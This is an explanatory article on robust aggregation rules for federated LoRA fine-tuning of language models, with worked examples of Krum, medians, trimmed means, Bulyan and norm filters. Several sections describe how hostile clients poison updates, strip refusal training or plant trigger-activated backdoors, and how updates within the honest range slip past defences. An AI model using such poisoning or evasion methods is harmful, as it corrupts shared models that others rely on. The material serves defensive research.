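# Byzantine-robust aggregation of sparse LoRA updates in federated fine-tuning of language models

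## Federated LoRA training, sparse updates and hostile clients

Federated learning trains one shared machine-learning model on data that never leaves its owners. A central server sends the model to participants called clients, which may be phones, clinics or companies. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back only the resulting change in the model's parameters, and the server merges these changes into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They designed it for mobile devices, whose data is often too private or too bulky to copy into a data centre. Developers now also apply it to large language models, mostly for fine-tuning, which is the further training of a finished model for a particular field or task.

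The server never sees the clients' data, so it cannot tell whether an update came from honest training, a broken device or an attacker. Byzantine-robust aggregation refers to rules that merge the clients' updates so that a minority of bad ones cannot decide the result. Researchers designed most of these rules for clients that all send complete updates of the same shape. But clients that fine-tune a language model often train only a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, and may send only part of its update to save bandwidth.

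### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. Write P for the parameters of the adapter, laid out as one long vector. At the start of a round the server picks some of the clients and broadcasts the current P to them. Client k trains the adapter on its own data for a while and ends up with its own version, P_k. It then computes its update, Δ_k = P_k − P, and uploads it. The server takes the weighted mean of the updates it receives,

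Δ̄ = Σ p_k Δ_k, with p_k = n_k / Σ n_j,

where n_k is the number of training examples that client k holds and the sums run over the clients in the round. The server adds Δ̄ to P, and the next round begins from there. This rule is FedAvg, short for federated averaging. A client with 3,000 examples counts three times as much as one with 1,000, and since the server cannot inspect the data it has to take those counts on trust.

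Shrestha, Sharif and colleagues (2026) simulated 80 clients in *Thermo-FL*, a system for small devices that overheat during training. In each round, ten clients each ran 32 optimiser steps on their own data. The researchers compared methods after 25 rounds.

### The adapter

A language model consists largely of weight matrices, and ordinary fine-tuning changes every entry of them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), proposed leaving each original matrix W₀ frozen and learning a correction to it in compressed form:

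W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small, often between 4 and 64, and α is a constant that sets the strength of the correction. Training changes only B and A. A starts with random entries and B with zeros, so their product is zero at first and the model behaves exactly as it did before. The model's weights change by the change in the scaled product, called the effective update. Different factors can give the same product, since doubling B and halving A leaves it unchanged.

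The adapter saves parameters because it has r × (d + k) entries, while the full matrix has d × k. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) tabulates the dimensions of many open models. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1-8B has 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a feed-forward width of 14,336. Each layer has four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) and three feed-forward matrices. At rank 16, the count for one layer is as follows.

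| Matrices in one layer | Dimensions of each | Frozen parameters | Trainable parameters, r = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query and output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 33,554,432 | 262,144 |
| Key and value | 1,024 × 4,096 | 8,388,608 | 163,840 |
| Feed-forward (three) | 14,336 × 4,096 | 176,160,768 | 884,736 |
| Whole layer | | 218,103,808 | 1,310,720 |

The adapter has 0.6% as many parameters as the layer it modifies. Over 32 layers, the adapters total about 41.9 million parameters, or 84 megabytes at two bytes each. Many users adapt fewer matrices. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices. Using rank 4 on the query and value matrices of GPT-3, they cut the file that stores a fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

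### Why clients send only part of an update

An 84-megabyte payload is small compared with the model, but a client has to send one in every round it joins. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *ECOLORA*, note that connections in many less-developed countries run below 2 megabits per second. At that speed, one upload takes more than five and a half minutes, and a server that waits for all its clients is held up by the slowest. Uploads are usually slower than downloads, and Kuo, Raje and colleagues (2024), in *Federated LoRA with Sparse Communication*, cite upload speeds up to eight times slower.

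The common remedy is top-k selection. The client trains as usual, computes its whole update, and then keeps only the k coordinates with the largest absolute values. Take an update with ten coordinates:

(0.9, −0.1, 0.05, −1.2, 0.3, 0, 0.7, −0.02, 0.15, −0.4).

With k = 3 the client keeps −1.2, 0.9 and 0.7. The support mask records where they stood, with a one for each coordinate sent and a zero for each one left out:

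(1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0).

Multiplying the update by the mask, coordinate by coordinate, gives the sparse update (0.9, 0, 0, −1.2, 0, 0, 0.7, 0, 0, 0), which has a density of 0.3. These three nonzero coordinates make up 91% of the original vector's squared length, so top-k selection reduces accuracy very little when a few entries account for most of an update.

The client has to send the mask with the values so the server can place each value correctly. Shrestha and colleagues encode the mask as a bitmap, with one bit per coordinate. On their test devices, compressing the whole adapter payload reduced it from 2.23 megabytes to 1.11, while sending a sparse version with a bitmap reduced it to 0.42. Liu and colleagues instead encode the gaps between the positions sent. At a density of 0.1, this takes about 4.8 bits per position, compared with 16 for a plain index.

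The mask also carries information that the sparse vector lacks. Seven of the ten entries above are zero, but the client computed a zero only for the sixth. The other six are gaps, coordinates that the client did not send. The server can fill the gaps with zeros before it averages, or it can use mask-aware averaging, which averages each coordinate only over the clients that sent it.

Kuo and colleagues matched the performance of full LoRA updates on four image and text tasks with 3 to 10 times less communication, sending a quarter of the coordinates in each direction between client and server. On one text-classification task, uploading one coordinate in 64 was still enough to reach their 70% accuracy target. Their models were small, with 85 and 124 million parameters, but later work on larger models reports savings of the same order. Liu and colleagues cut uploaded parameters by up to 89%.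 Their clients store the coordinates they did not send and add them to the next round's update, so that small changes are eventually sent. Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *FedSRD*, found that selecting entries by magnitude alone loses performance at high sparsity because it treats B and A separately. A small entry in B can matter a great deal if it multiplies a large row of A, so they rank each entry by its size times the norm of the row or column it multiplies in the other factor. This changes which entries are sent, but the server still receives a sparse update.

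### Freezing layers and dropping coordinates

A client can also save work by freezing part of the adapter. The server then receives no update for the frozen coordinates, just as when a client computes changes to coordinates and drops them before sending, but here the client never computes those changes.

Kuo and colleagues compared their method with SparseAdapter, which picks a subset of the adapter's weights after one round and freezes the others for the rest of training. At a density of one quarter, SparseAdapter was less accurate than full LoRA on all four tasks, while clients that trained all the adapter's weights and trimmed only the upload matched full LoRA. Freezing saved little computation, because most of it goes into running the large frozen model.

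In Thermo-FL, a client measures its own temperature and, as it heats up, trains a smaller share of the adapter's layers (from all of them down to a fifth in the simulation) and then transmits a smaller share of the coordinates (from 50% down to 5%). The layers that stay trainable are always the last ones, so a hot device contributes nothing to the early layers. Honest clients in the same round can therefore send updates with very different supports, and any rule that treats an unusual support as suspicious will tend to penalise hot devices.

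Sparsity can also follow a schedule. Liu and colleagues divide the adapter into segments, and the client's number and the round number determine which segment each client uploads, so the server knows in advance which coordinates to expect. Under top-k selection the server does not know this, and a hostile client can choose which coordinates to upload as freely as their values.

### What a hostile client can do

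The term Byzantine comes from distributed computing, where it describes a component that may behave arbitrarily. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) applied this model to machine learning in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*. Up to f of the n clients are Byzantine, and each of those may send any vector. The definition also covers accidental faults, such as a stalled process or a badly skewed data sample. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026) makes the same division in LoRA training, where every participant is either benign or Byzantine.

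A threat model must also specify what the attackers know, whether they can collude, how the server behaves and whether each client has a distinct identity. A defence's guarantee holds only under these assumptions. Blanchard and colleagues assume that Byzantine clients know the server's aggregation rule and what every other client has sent, and that they can coordinate. Most experiments test a weaker attack, in which each hostile client corrupts its own update by a fixed recipe. The server is assumed to follow the protocol. Shrestha and colleagues call theirs honest-but-curious, meaning that it aggregates faithfully but may inspect what it receives. They also assume that every client has one distinct identity, because otherwise a single attacker could register enough clients to exceed any limit on the hostile share.

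The share of hostile clients varies from round to round. In the Thermo-FL simulation, 16 of the 80 clients (20%) were hostile, which puts two on average among the ten in a round. If the server samples uniformly, about one round in nine contains four or more hostile clients, and about one in 42 contains five or more, which leaves the honest clients without a majority. Over 25 rounds, the chance of at least one round without an honest majority is about 45%. The assumption behind a rule that tolerates any minority of bad updates can therefore fail in some rounds, even though 80% of all clients are honest.

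Blanchard and colleagues also assume that honest updates are independent draws from the same distribution, scattered around the true direction of improvement. Federated data seldom fits this assumption. A clinic and a law firm hold different text, so their honest updates point in different directions. The more widely honest updates spread, the harder it is to detect a hostile one among them. Experimenters imitate such non-IID (not independent and identically distributed) data by splitting a dataset unevenly among clients. In the most uneven split that Kuo and colleagues tried, more than 90% of each client's examples belonged to a single category.

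### Three things an attacker may want

The crudest attacks aim to ruin the model's accuracy or keep training from converging. An operator who tests the model on ordinary questions will notice, though perhaps only after many wasted training rounds.

An attacker may instead want a model that works well but complies with harmful requests. Developers train language models to refuse such requests, and further fine-tuning can undo that training. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes hostile clients that run the training procedure correctly on data that teaches the wrong behaviour. Because their updates come from real training, the server has difficulty telling them from those of other clients. Accuracy tests don't detect this attack, so the operator has to test specifically for refusals.

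The third aim is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen. Without the trigger the model answers normally, so it can pass both accuracy and refusal tests. The survey *Federated Large Language Models* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lists backdoors alongside data and model poisoning, and its possible harms include wrong results on specific inputs and a general loss of performance.

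These aims require different evidence. Preserving accuracy under attack shows that a defence handles the first. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) reports that traditional statistical defences fail against malicious clients in LoRA training, so success against one kind of attack does not reliably predict success against the others.

### Why a plain mean offers no protection

Suppose ten equally weighted clients each send an update for one coordinate. Nine honest clients send +1 and one hostile client sends −20. The mean is (9 − 20)/10 = −1.1, so the hostile client has reversed the step and made it slightly larger than the +1 the honest clients sent.

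The hostile client can move the mean to any value u by sending 10u − 9 instead of −20, and it can do so on every coordinate at once. Blanchard and colleagues proved more generally that if the server combines updates with a fixed linear formula that gives every client a non-zero weight, a single Byzantine client that knows the other updates can make the result equal any vector. Changing the weights does not help unless the server already knows whose weight to set to zero. Adding honest clients does not help either, because the attacker can send a larger number. Every robust rule must therefore depart from the plain mean, by leaving out some updates or limiting how far each can move the result.

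Tests mostly use much simpler corruptions than this. In a sign flip, the hostile client trains honestly and then multiplies its update by a negative number. The Thermo-FL simulation uses −3, which reverses the update's direction and triples its length. A scaling attack keeps the direction but increases the length so that the hostile update outweighs the others. A noise attack adds random numbers to the update. Shrestha and colleagues apply the corruption after top-k selection, so a client that flips signs still sends the same support as an honest client would.

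Even the sign flip does real damage to a mean. If all honest updates were alike, two flipped updates among ten would shrink the average step to (8 − 6)/10, a fifth of its size without an attack, and three would reverse it. With 16 hostile clients in 80, three or more appear in roughly one round in three. This is only a rough guide because real updates differ from one another, but the measured result fits it. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a model with 0.5 billion parameters scored 27.4% before fine-tuning and 33.2% after 25 rounds of FedAvg with full updates and no attack. With sign-flipping clients it scored 24.6%, lower than before fine-tuning.

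## Aggregation rules built on distances, medians and trimming

A plain mean fails because one client can move it anywhere. The first robust rules for machine learning replaced it with statistics that extreme values barely affect. Krum compares whole updates and picks one that has many others close by. The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean treat each coordinate separately and disregard the extremes. Bulyan applies Krum, then trims each coordinate. Unlike FedAvg, all four count each client once, however many training examples it reports, so a hostile client gains nothing by exaggerating its dataset size.

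Here n is the number of clients in a round, and f is the largest number of hostile clients the rule must withstand. The operator must choose f in advance for every rule except the median.

### Krum

Blanchard and colleagues showed that avoiding outliers by choosing the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others withstands only one hostile client. If there are more, some can send remote updates that drag the centre of the whole set away from the honest updates, and another can send an update near the displaced centre, which the rule then chooses. This attack works because remote updates count in every total. A safer rule would pick the most compact group of n − f updates, but with 80 clients and f = 16 it would have to examine about 27 quadrillion groups.

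Krum gets a similar effect cheaply by counting only near neighbours:

1. For each update, the server computes the squared distance to every other update.
2. It adds up the n − f − 2 smallest of these distances. The sum is the update's score.
3. It outputs the update with the lowest score and discards the rest.

Krum needs n ≥ 2f + 3 clients to tolerate f Byzantine ones. Its computation grows roughly with the square of the number of clients but only linearly with the length of the update, so it remains practical for adapters with millions of parameters.

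Suppose seven clients train an adapter with only two parameters, and the operator sets f = 1. Clients 1 to 6 are honest, but client 6 has unusual data. Client 7 is hostile and pushes in the opposite direction. Each score is the sum of 7 − 1 − 2 = 4 distances.

| Client | Update | Four smallest squared distances | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 1) | 4, 5, 5, 9 | 23 |
| 2 | (5, 3) | 2, 2, 5, 5 | 14 |
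| 3 | (6, 1) | 1, 4, 5, 13 | 23 |
| 4 | (6, 2) | 1, 2, 5, 8 | 16 |
| 5 | (4, 4) | 2, 8, 9, 13 | 32 |
| 6 (unusual data) | (11, 7) | 50, 52, 58, 61 | 221 |
| 7 (hostile) | (−15, −4) | 386, 425, 449, 466 | 1,726 |

Krum outputs client 2's update, (5, 3). The mean of the six honest updates is (6, 3). The mean of all seven is (3, 2), so under plain averaging the hostile client would have halved the step on the first coordinate.

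The proof depends on how many neighbours each score counts. Each score leaves out f + 1 of the other updates. For an honest client, at most f of those left out can be hostile, so at least one is honest and lies no nearer than any counted neighbour. Distances between honest updates therefore limit an honest client's score, even when some of its neighbours are hostile. A hostile update can be selected only if its score is no higher than an honest client's, and since its neighbours include at least one honest update, it must lie fairly close to honest updates.

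### Multi-Krum

Krum uses one client's update and discards the rest, whereas Multi-Krum averages m low-scoring updates. Blanchard and colleagues analysed a version in which the server picks the lowest-scoring update, removes it, rescores the remaining updates and repeats, which works as long as n − m > 2f + 2. They also suggested scoring the updates once and taking the m lowest, but left open whether this is robust. Practitioners came to prefer Multi-Krum to Krum anyway. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave the first proof that scoring once is robust.

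In the example, Multi-Krum with m = 6 drops only client 7 and returns (6, 3), the mean of the honest updates. With m = 5, it also drops client 6, which is honest, and returns (5, 2.2).

Counting one more neighbour in the score also lets the rule withstand more hostile clients. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) counts n − f − 1 neighbours instead of n − f − 2, which relaxes the condition from f < (n − 2)/2 to f < n/2. With ten clients, the rule can then withstand four hostile clients instead of three. Bareilles and colleagues use the same count, so their results hold for any hostile minority.

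### Coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses two rules that treat each coordinate separately instead of comparing whole updates. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the clients' values for each coordinate, or the average of the two middle values if n is even. The trimmed mean removes the f largest and f smallest values of each coordinate and averages the remaining n − 2f.

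In the example, the sorted first-coordinate values are −15, 4, 4, 5, 6, 6 and 11, and the sorted second-coordinate values are −4, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7. The median is (5, 2), an update that no client sent. The trimmed mean with f = 1 is (5, 2.2). The server always trims both ends, so it removes client 6's values at the upper end as well as client 7's at the lower end.

The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean both need an honest majority, n ≥ 2f + 1, where n is the number of clients and f is the maximum number that are hostile. With that majority, the median of each coordinate lies between the smallest and largest honest values, inclusive. The same holds for the trimmed mean, because any hostile value that remains after trimming lies between two honest values or equals one.

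Unlike the trimmed mean, the median doesn't require the operator to estimate f. The trimmed mean must remove at least the hostile share from each end, and removing much more wastes honest data. But the median differs from the mean when honest values are skewed. In the example, even without client 7, the median would be (5.5, 2.5), below the honest mean of (6, 3), because client 6 raises the mean but hardly moves the median. Yin and colleagues found that this skew adds a term to the median's error, which matters when each client has few training examples. Their trimmed mean avoids that term but needs the stronger assumption that very large gradient values are rare.

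Their tests on handwritten digits fit the theory. With 5% of 40 machines training on wrong labels, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 76.8% under the mean, but only to 87.2% under the median and 86.9% under the trimmed mean. However, they had split the data at random, so the honest machines all held similar samples, and every machine sent a complete update. If clients instead send sparse updates and the missing entries are filled with zeros, the median is zero for any coordinate that most clients left out.

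### Bulyan

Distance rules can miss a large change to a single coordinate when updates have many coordinates, because distance combines the differences across all of them. If honest values typically vary by an amount σ on each of d coordinates, honest updates lie about σ√d from their centre. An update that differs from the centre by σ√d on one coordinate and matches it on the others would lie at the same distance. For an 8-billion-parameter model with 41.9 million adapter parameters at rank 16, that one coordinate could differ by about 6,500σ.

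El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, argued from this that proving convergence is not enough, because training can converge to a poor model. They proposed Bulyan, which has two stages:

1. The server runs Krum, sets the chosen update aside and runs Krum again on the rest, until it has selected n − 2f updates.
2. For each coordinate, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4f values closest to that median.

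Bulyan's first stage removes updates that are far from the others as whole vectors. Its second stage limits how much any selected update can change a single coordinate. Bulyan needs n ≥ 4f + 3 because the selection may still contain all f hostile updates, and honest ones have to outnumber them. With seven clients and f = 1, it selects five updates and averages three values per coordinate. To withstand two hostile clients, the median needs five clients in the round, Krum needs seven and Bulyan needs eleven.

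### What a robustness guarantee promises

A rule that always returns zero is immune to hostile clients, but it also learns nothing. A useful guarantee therefore has to compare the output with what honest clients would have produced. Bareilles and colleagues use the following form. Let F be the rule's output, S any group of n − f updates, and x̄ the mean of that group. A rule is robust if there is a constant κ such that

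‖F − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) Σ ‖x_i − x̄‖²,

where the sum runs over the updates x_i in S. The right-hand side is κ times the group's spread, meaning the average squared distance of its members from their mean. The inequality must hold for every possible set of updates and every choice of S, since the server doesn't know which group is the honest one. The smallest constant that always works is the rule's robustness coefficient.

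In the example, the honest spread is 10. The squared error is 1 for Krum, 2 for the median, 1.64 for the trimmed mean and 10 for the plain mean. The coefficient describes the worst case rather than a single example like this one. The plain mean has no finite coefficient because its error grows without limit as the hostile update gets longer.

Bareilles and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds on the coefficients of Krum and Multi-Krum, but nobody has computed the exact values. The table gives these bounds for two cases.

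| Clients and limit | Lower bound for any rule | Krum | Multi-Krum, m = n − f |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 10, f = 2 | 0.33 | 1.00 to 7.77 | 1.33 to 4.43 |
| n = 100, f = 10 | 0.13 | 1.20 to 6.56 | 0.50 to 2.62 |

Krum's coefficient stays near or above 1 in large groups, even when few clients are hostile, because Krum outputs a single client's update, which carries that client's own deviation however many others took part. Multi-Krum averages several updates, which removes much of this deviation. When the hostile share is very small, its upper bound improves on Krum's once it averages more than about 17% of the clients' updates. The exact coefficients for the median and the trimmed mean are still unknown.

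A guarantee for one round carries over to training. If honest clients send unbiased gradients, training still converges, with an added error that grows at most in proportion to κ. The older theorem of Blanchard and colleagues has a stricter condition. It requires the typical distance of an honest update from the true direction, multiplied by

η = √(2(n − f + [f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)] / (n − 2f − 2))),

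to be smaller than the length of the true direction. With n = 10 and f = 2, η is 6, so honest updates may typically stray by no more than a sixth of that length. Near the end of training the true gradient becomes short and the condition fails. The theorem therefore promises only that the model reaches a region where the loss is nearly flat.

A bound on the output's distance from the honest mean also doesn't guarantee that the output points in the right direction. In the seven-client example, the squared length of the honest mean is 45. The upper bound for Krum allows a squared error of 70, so an output could point the wrong way and still satisfy the bound. For Multi-Krum with m = 6, the bound is 33, which rules out a reversed step. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of attacks and defences, describes an attack that exploits the difference between bounding distance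 and bounding direction.

### Why varied data puts a floor under the error

No rule can have a robustness coefficient below f/(n − 2f), and a small case shows why. Seven clients send one number each, and f = 1. Six send 0 and one sends 1. The server has two explanations to choose from:

- The client that sent 1 is hostile. The six honest clients agree exactly, so their spread is zero and a robust rule must return 0.
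- The client that sent 1 is honest and has unusual data, while one of the six that sent 0 is hostile. The honest mean is then 1/6 and the honest spread is 5/36.

The server receives the same seven numbers in both cases, so it has to return 0 in both. In the second case, the squared error is 1/36, which is f/(n − 2f) = 1/5 of the spread. Better software or more computation would not help, because the updates don't contain the information needed to tell the two cases apart.

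If a share q of the clients is hostile, the error floor is q/(1 − 2q) times the spread of the honest updates. The multiplier is 0.13 at 10% hostile, 0.33 at 20% and 2 at 40%. Adding clients without changing q does not lower the floor unless it also reduces the honest spread.

How far the spread can shrink depends on the data. Yin and colleagues studied clients that all draw their examples from the same distribution. With s examples per client, they showed that the error of any method is at least of the order of

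q/√s + √(d/(sn)).

Both terms fall towards zero as clients collect more examples, because honest clients with similar data produce increasingly similar updates. Under non-IID data, honest updates would still differ even with unlimited examples, so part of the spread remains and a hostile client can exploit it.

The choice of rule also matters for long updates. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) compares worst-case errors when the only assumption is a limit σ on the spread of honest updates in any single direction. The error of the median and the trimmed mean can grow as σ√(qd), while the best known estimators achieve about σ√q. The difference is the same factor √d that motivated Bulyan. The stronger assumptions of Yin and colleagues give a better dependence on the hostile share, but a guarantee for an adapter with millions of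 parameters may be too loose to predict much about a particular training run.

### Corruption within the honest spread

All these rules give little weight to values or updates that lie unusually far from the rest. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that hostile clients can do damage without sending such outliers. Honest updates always differ somewhat, so every coordinate has a normal range of values. A hostile update can stay within this range, and some honest updates may lie farther from the centre. If several hostile clients push their updates in the same direction, they still shift the result.

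In the first coordinate of the example, the six honest values are 4, 4, 5, 6, 6 and 11, with a median of 5.5. Adding a hostile value of either −15 or 4 lowers the median to 5. An operator who inspected the values would notice −15, but 4 would not stand out because two honest clients also sent it.

One such shift is small, but over many rounds the random deviations of honest clients partly cancel, while hostile clients can push in the same direction every time. Bulyan does not solve this, because both its stages rely on hostile values being far from the others. An update that passes Krum's distance test and lies near the median on each coordinate goes into the average.

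This is consistent with the robustness guarantees, which keep the output within a certain distance of the honest mean, but that distance can be large enough for a harmful change. The 2019 analysis assumes that honest clients draw their data from the same distribution, as most work on defences did at the time. Non-IID data widens the normal range further.

Zhang and colleagues report in their survey that Krum, Multi-Krum and the median work well against simple attacks such as random noise and sign flips. Updates designed to resemble honest ones are harder to detect. In the extreme case, a hostile client sends a copy of an honest client's update. No test of the update's values can distinguish the copy from the original, but the copy gives the honest client's update extra influence on the model. When clients hold different data, this tilts the model towards that client's data at the expense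 of the others'.

### When sampling removes the honest majority

The tolerance conditions apply to the clients in a round, while an operator usually has an estimate for the whole population. For the simulation by Shrestha and colleagues, with 16 hostile clients among 80 and ten per round, the risk of losing the honest majority follows from the hypergeometric distribution. If the server draws the ten uniformly and without replacement, and X of them are hostile, the probability that at least half are hostile is

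P(X ≥ 5) = Σ C(16, x) · C(64, 10 − x) / C(80, 10), for x = 5 to 10,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The terms for x = 5, 6 and 7 are 0.0202, 0.0031 and 0.0003, and the rest are negligible, so the total is about 0.024, or 2.4% of rounds. If the server draws a fresh sample each time, the probability of at least one such round in 25 is

1 − (1 − 0.0236)²⁵ ≈ 0.45.

This calculation is about sampling, so it holds whatever the hostile clients send. Rules that need more than a bare majority reach their limits sooner. The same formula with a lower starting value for x gives the following figures.

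| Rule | Condition | Most hostile clients tolerated among 10 | Rounds above that limit | Chance of at least one in 25 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, trimmed mean | n ≥ 2f + 1 | 4 | 2.4% | 45% |
| Krum, original score | n ≥ 2f + 3 | 3 | 10.6% | 94% |
| Bulyan | n ≥ 4f + 3 | 1 | 64% | over 99.9% |

Multi-Krum with the newer neighbour count has the same limit as the median. Bulyan has the strictest condition and would fail to meet it in most rounds, since the average sample already contains two hostile clients. The guarantee does not apply to a round above the limit, but such a round does not necessarily ruin the model, because the hostile updates may be weak and later rounds may repair the damage.

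The operator also has to choose f without knowing how many hostile clients the server has drawn. Setting f = 2, the average number of hostile clients per round, leaves the trimmed mean with six values per coordinate, but about 32% of rounds contain more than two hostile clients. Setting f = 4 covers nearly all rounds but leaves only two of the ten values, so the trimmed mean becomes identical to the median and loses its advantage of averaging over more values.

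The hostile share changes with sampling, and it also changes when hostile clients train honestly in some rounds and attack in others. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers this second case. It points out that most robust rules assume a fixed and fairly low hostile share, so a threshold that suits one round may discard honest updates in the next or let hostile ones through. Its method avoids an estimate of f, but the server must know at least two clients that are certainly honest, which many deployments cannot provide.

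Sampling 20 of the 80 clients in each round instead of 10 reduces the probability that at least half of the sample is hostile from 2.4% to about 0.04%. The probability of this happening at least once in 25 rounds falls from 45% to just under 1%. The larger sample also doubles the number of uploads per round, which uses up part of the bandwidth that sparse updates save.

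## Limiting the size of an update: norm filters and clipping

A hostile client usually has to send a large update to outweigh many honest ones. The server can guard against this using only each update's Euclidean norm, without comparing clients in pairs as Krum does. A norm filter discards updates whose norm exceeds a limit, while clipping scales them down to the limit. The limit is hard to choose because the norms of honest updates vary from round to round and, when clients send sparse updates, from device to device.

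### A limit that follows the median

TERRA, the server-side defence in Thermo-FL, starts with a norm filter. Let s_k be the norm of client k's sparse update and m the median norm in the round. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median of the distances |s_k − m|. Like the standard deviation, it measures spread, but a few extreme values hardly affect it. The server keeps client k if

s_k ≤ m + λ · MAD.

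Shrestha and colleagues set λ to 2.5. Suppose ten clients send updates with the following norms, and the last two clients are hostile:

0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 3.0, 3.6.

1. The median is (1.1 + 1.2)/2 = 1.15.
2. The distances from the median are 0.35, 0.25, 0.15, 0.15, 0.05, 0.05, 0.15, 0.35, 1.85 and 2.45.
3. In sorted order, the two middle distances are 0.15 and 0.25, so the MAD is 0.20.
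4. The limit is 1.15 + 2.5 × 0.20 = 1.65.

The server rejects the two hostile updates and keeps the rest. A limit of 2.5 standard deviations above the mean would be 3.82 and would keep all ten, because the hostile norms raise both the mean and the standard deviation.

In *Achieving Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via Layer-Adaptive Sparsified Model Aggregation*, Xu, Zhang and Hu (2024) propose LASA, which measures how many standard deviations each norm lies from the median and discards those beyond a chosen radius, whether they are too large or too small. In the example, the hostile norms score 2.0 and 2.7, so a radius of 2.5 would let one of them through. Longer hostile updates would not necessarily score higher, since they also increase the standard deviation, a problem the MAD avoids. If the eight honest norms were identical and the two hostile norms were equal, both hostile updates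 would score exactly 2.5, however long they were.

TERRA's filter also rejects some honest clients' updates when there is no attack. If the norms of honest updates are normally distributed, the MAD is about 0.67 standard deviations, so the limit lies about 1.7 standard deviations above the median. In a round with many clients, about 4.6% of honest updates would exceed it.

Like the median, the filter needs an honest majority. If five of ten norms lie near 1 and the other five near 3, the median is about 2, the MAD about 1 and the limit about 4.5, so every update passes. The filter also does not stop a client from gaining weight in the average by overstating how many training examples it holds. No test based on norms can detect that a client has reversed the sign of its update, because the reversal leaves the norm unchanged.

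### With only two clients

Shrestha and colleagues also ran Thermo-FL on two Jetson boards (small computers for edge devices), with a laptop as the server. With only two clients, the norm filter's behaviour depends on how the software computes the median.

Call the two norms a and b, with a smaller than b. The usual median is (a + b)/2. Both norms lie (b − a)/2 away from it, so the MAD is also (b − a)/2. The larger update passes if

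b ≤ (a + b)/2 + λ(b − a)/2.

Subtracting (a + b)/2 from both sides gives (b − a)/2 ≤ λ(b − a)/2, which holds whenever λ is at least 1. TERRA sets λ to 2.5, so the filter can never reject either client.

This calculation averages the two middle values, as NumPy does, but PyTorch's *torch.median* returns the lower one. With PyTorch, the median is a, the distances from it are 0 and b − a, and the MAD is 0. The limit therefore equals a, and the server rejects the larger update for any λ. In one test on the boards, the hostile client multiplied its update by −10. If the honest norm is 1 and the hostile norm is 10, the two conventions give the following results.

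| Median of two values | Median | MAD | Limit, λ = 2.5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their average | 5.5 | 4.5 | 16.75 | Keeps both |
| The lower one | 1 | 0 | 1 | Rejects the hostile update |

The lower median stops this attack only because the hostile update has the larger norm. If its norm were smaller, the server would discard the honest client's update and train on the hostile one alone. With two honest clients, the server would discard one of their updates in every round unless the norms were equal.

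Shrestha and colleagues define the filter using the "median" and built their simulator in PyTorch, so they may have used either the lower of the two middle values or their average. If they used the average, the norm filter contributed nothing in the two-client test, and the defense came entirely from TERRA's later stages. The choice matters much less with more clients. In the ten-client example, using the lower median reduces the limit only from 1.65 to 1.60.

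### Three uses of clipping

Norm clipping scales a whole update down to a limit C:

Δ′ = Δ · min(1, C/‖Δ‖).

Clipping the update (6, 2, 3), which has norm 7, to a limit of 3.5 gives (3, 1, 1.5), which has half the length and the same direction. If every update is clipped to a norm of at most C, no client can contribute more than C/n in norm to an equally weighted mean of n updates. Clipping can shrink a harmful update but doesn't change its direction.

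Coordinate clipping caps each value separately. A cap of 3 turns (6, 2, 3) into (3, 2, 3), which points about 19 degrees away from the original. TERRA clips in this way after its norm filter and a directional check. The server pools the absolute values of all the coordinates that the remaining clients sent and sets the cap at the 0.80 quantile, the value that 80% of them do not exceed. Suppose the pool contains

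0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.1, 6.0.

With the usual interpolation between neighbouring values, the cap is 0.86. The server reduces 6.0 to about a seventh and 1.1 by about a fifth. It reduces roughly a fifth of the pooled values in every round, with or without an attack.

The pool of values used to set the clipping threshold has to exclude coordinates that clients did not send. At a density of 20% or less, those coordinates are zeros that make up at least 80% of the full vector. Including them would make the 0.80 quantile zero, and clipping at that threshold would erase the update.

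Capping the coordinates also limits the length of the whole update. Write q for the cap, d for the number of adapter parameters and ρ_max for the highest density a client may use. A clipped update has at most ρ_max·d nonzero coordinates, each contributing at most q² to the squared norm. Hence

‖Δ′‖² ≤ ρ_max · d · q², and so ‖Δ′‖ ≤ q√(ρ_max · d).

For an adapter with 41.9 million parameters and a maximum density of 50%, the bound is about 4,580q. An update reaches it only if it uses every permitted coordinate at the cap. The bound holds only if clients respect the density limit, which the server can check by counting the ones in each mask.

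Clients that send more coordinates contribute more values to the pool. A cool device that sends 50% of its coordinates supplies ten times as many values as a hot one that sends 5%, so two cool clients in a round with eight hot ones supply 71% of the pool. If most of the cool clients' values are small, the cap drops and the server may clip up to 70% of the coordinates from the other eight. This can happen without an attack, but a hostile client can also cause it by sending many small values.

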